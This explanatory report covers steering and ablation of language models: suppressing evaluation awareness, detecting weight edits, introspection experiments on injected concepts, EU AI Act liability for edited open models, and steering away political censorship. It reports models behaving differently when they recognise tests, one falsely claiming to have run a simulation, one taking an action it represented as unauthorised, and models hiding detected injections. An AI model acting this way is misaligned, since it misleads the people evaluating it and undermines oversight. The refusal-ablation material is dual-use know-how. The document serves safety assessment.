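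In tests on an early version of Mythos Preview, suppression also mainly increased cooperation with misuse and had little effect on deception. By contrast, *I read all 232 pages of the Opus 4.7 system card*, a blog post, quotes the card as reporting that suppression increased deceptive behaviour more in Opus 4.7 than in recent earlier models. Anthropic found in June 2026 that Claude Sonnet 5 mentions being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seem to largely distinguish tests from real use. So far the effects on behaviour have been modest.

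### How far can assessors rely on suppression?

Suppression can reveal behaviour that ordinary tests miss. Sonnet 4.5 had a perfect record on the honeypot scenarios, and suppression showed that this was partly an effect of the test. Suppression can also show whether the model uses a representation, which reading the hidden states cannot. Anthropic's September *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 relied on reading. In one case, the model claimed to have run a simulation, but the readout indicated that it had not. Such a readout can reveal that a statement is false, but not why the model made it.

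The main argument against relying on suppression is that a reassuring result may only mean the suppression was too weak. Subtracting a fixed vector does not change the difference between "test" and "real" hidden states at the edited layer, so later layers may still distinguish them. Anthropic could not steer Opus 4.6 much more strongly without producing unusual outputs. The model may therefore still have recognised the test despite its near-zero blackmail rate, and the activation oracle suggested that it often did.

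An alarming result is also ambiguous. Anthropic notes that Opus 4.6 may recognise misuse partly by considering whether a request is a test. If it does the same in real use, suppressing that reasoning removes a defence the released model has, so the edited model looks worse.

Evaluation awareness does not always improve behaviour. In some Mythos 5.1 transcripts, the hidden states indicated that the model represented the environment as fake and an action as unauthorised, yet it took the action anyway. Suppressing awareness in such a case might make the model behave better. Assessors therefore cannot assume that the suppressed model behaves as it would in real use, or that its rate of bad behaviour is an upper or lower limit on the rate in real use.

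The case for using suppression as a permanent safeguard is even weaker. Assessors can learn from a partial effect, but a safeguard has to work on nearly every prompt. Even the most successful ablation meant to stop a model from giving in to objections did not prevent most of the flips.

### Can anyone tell that a model has been edited?

Anyone who has both sets of weights can see whether they differ, and an ablation in the weights leaves a recognisable trace. It replaces each output matrix $W$ with $W' = (I - vv^\top)W$, so

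$$W' - W = -v\,(v^\top W).$$

Every column of the difference is a multiple of $v$. For example, if $v = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $W$ is the identity matrix, the columns are $(-0.36, -0.48)$ and $(-0.48, -0.64)$, which are $-0.6v$ and $-0.8v$. An assessor can therefore recover the direction, then run texts through the original model to see which property varies along it.

The edit leaves a trace in the weights, which can be checked even if the original model is unavailable. Since $v^\top W' = 0$ for every edited matrix, no layer writes anything along the direction $v$, apart from rounding errors. There is no obvious reason for ordinary training to produce this pattern. Other editing procedures would leave different traces, and publishers do not always fully describe the procedure they used.

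Comparing weights tells assessors little about how the model's behaviour has changed. They can learn more by comparing its answers with the original's, and may find changed dispositions even on tasks that never triggered refusals, as with the stock predictions. They can also compare internal features. Anthropic examines which dictionary entries become more or less active between stages of training, and found a large increase in evaluation awareness in Sonnet 4.5 but nothing particularly concerning in Opus 4.6.

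Comparing weights does not reveal edits that a provider makes only to hidden states while the model runs. Users of a hosted model cannot see the weights either, so they depend on the provider to disclose its interventions. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the forum LessWrong, describes a case from June 2026. Anthropic had announced in a system card that, in a narrow set of cases, it would alter requests and steer the model without telling the user, to avoid helping with the development of frontier models. After strong criticism, Anthropic changed this within 48 hours, and users can now see when a less capable model takes over. Without the announcement, users would probably not have noticed the steering.

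### Do models notice changes to their own hidden states?

If models could report edits, assessors might ask them whether they had been edited. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) tested this by telling Claude models that someone might inject "thoughts" into their activations, then adding a concept vector in only some trials. At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 detected the injection and named the concept about 20% of the time. They reported the injection before writing anything that could have revealed the concept. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) gives their false-alarm rate as about 0%.

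A smaller model may answer "yes" when asked about an injected thought without having detected one. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) compared this question with others whose answer is plainly no, such as whether humans can breathe underwater. Steering can bias Llama 3.1 8B towards "yes" in general, which looks like introspection if researchers ask only about injected thoughts. The much larger Claude models may not have this problem.

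Models may also detect a disturbance without being able to identify it. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) reaches this conclusion from tests of 821 concepts on two of the largest open models. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), as summarised in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, likewise found that models can detect an anomaly but often make up the concept behind it.

A model can also detect an intervention without reporting it. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) injected concepts into the earlier context of a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The model normally denied the injection, although its residual stream contained clear signs of detection, which faded in the last layers. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, the model's sensitivity to injection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false positives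 rose by only 0.6%. Its answers also gave more information about which of nine concepts had been injected, rising from 0.61 to 1.05 bits. Perfect identification would give 3.17 bits if all nine were equally likely.

Training makes models much better at detecting steering. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports that Rivera and Africa (2026) fine-tuned models to detect steering with up to 95.5% accuracy and no false positives. The models also named 71.2% of concepts they had not been trained on.

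All these experiments *add* a concept. Removing one may be harder for a model to notice, because ablation that resets a component to its average value leaves nothing unusually large to detect. A model's denial that it has been edited is therefore very weak evidence that it hasn't been. If a model does notice steering, assessors have a different problem, because the edit meant to suppress evaluation awareness could itself be a sign to the model that it is being tested.

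### Who answers for an edited open-weight model?

Under the European Union's AI Act, in force since August 2024, providers of general-purpose models have legal duties. The European Commission (2025) issued guidelines on when someone who modifies such a model also becomes a provider. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a guide by the law firm CMS, the central test is whether the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rule of thumb, a modification meets this test if it uses more than a third of the computation used to train the original model.

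A direction edit uses very little computation. For a model with 8 billion parameters, estimating a mean difference from 1,000 texts of 100 tokens takes about $1.6 \times 10^{15}$ arithmetic operations, at roughly two operations per parameter per token. According to the law firm Freshfields, the threshold for models without systemic risk is a third of $10^{23}$ operations if the original figure is unknown. That is about 20 million times what the edit uses.

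The computation rule is only an indication, though. *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) notes that the assessment is case by case, and that few current modifications are expected to reach the threshold. Someone could argue that an edit that removes most refusals significantly changes a model's systemic risk, even if it takes little computation. Computation is a poor measure of this change because an edit's effect depends on which direction it removes.

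Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) explains that an editor who became a provider would have duties only for the modification, and that later development by or on behalf of the original provider counts as part of the same model. If an edit by someone unconnected to the original provider does not meet the test for becoming a provider, there may be no provider responsible for that edit.

### Political censorship in open models

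Editing can also remove restrictions that many users would consider illegitimate. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) explains that Chinese law requires content filtering, which developers implement both in training and in the online service. It distinguishes "hard" censorship (refusal) from "soft" censorship (evasion or deflection). It cites Naseh and colleagues (2025), who found that the censorship in DeepSeek's R1 model persists across languages and passes to models trained on R1's outputs. Filtering in the online service cannot fully explain these findings, which point to the weights as the source of the censorship.

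*Steering the CensorShip* (2025) describes vectors that control refusals and the suppression of written reasoning. In one example, a model declined to help with political satire and left its reasoning section empty. Moderate steering brought back some reasoning, but getting an answer took stronger steering.

*Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* identifies a feature for alignment with the Chinese government in both DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3. To test it, the researchers steered each model at 17 strengths, from strongly negative to strongly positive, on 30 neutrally worded questions about topics such as Tiananmen Square and press freedom. Claude Opus 4.1 rated the answers for censorship and agreement with official positions.

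Removing only refusals could leave much of the censorship in place. Across the nine open-weight models in *Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned*, slanted answers were far more common than refusals. A model that answers every question may still repeat the official position, and users may find a slanted answer harder to recognise than a refusal.

The same methods can also introduce a political slant. *Multilingual Political Views of Large Language Models* (2025) shifts models' positions on a political test in several languages. It also describes how Kim and colleagues (2025) used probe directions to move models along the American liberal–conservative scale. Users cannot tell from a label such as "uncensored" whether whoever edited the model removed a slant, left it in place or replaced it with another. To find out, assessors would have to ask the original and edited models the same political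 questions and score the framing of the answers as well as the refusals.
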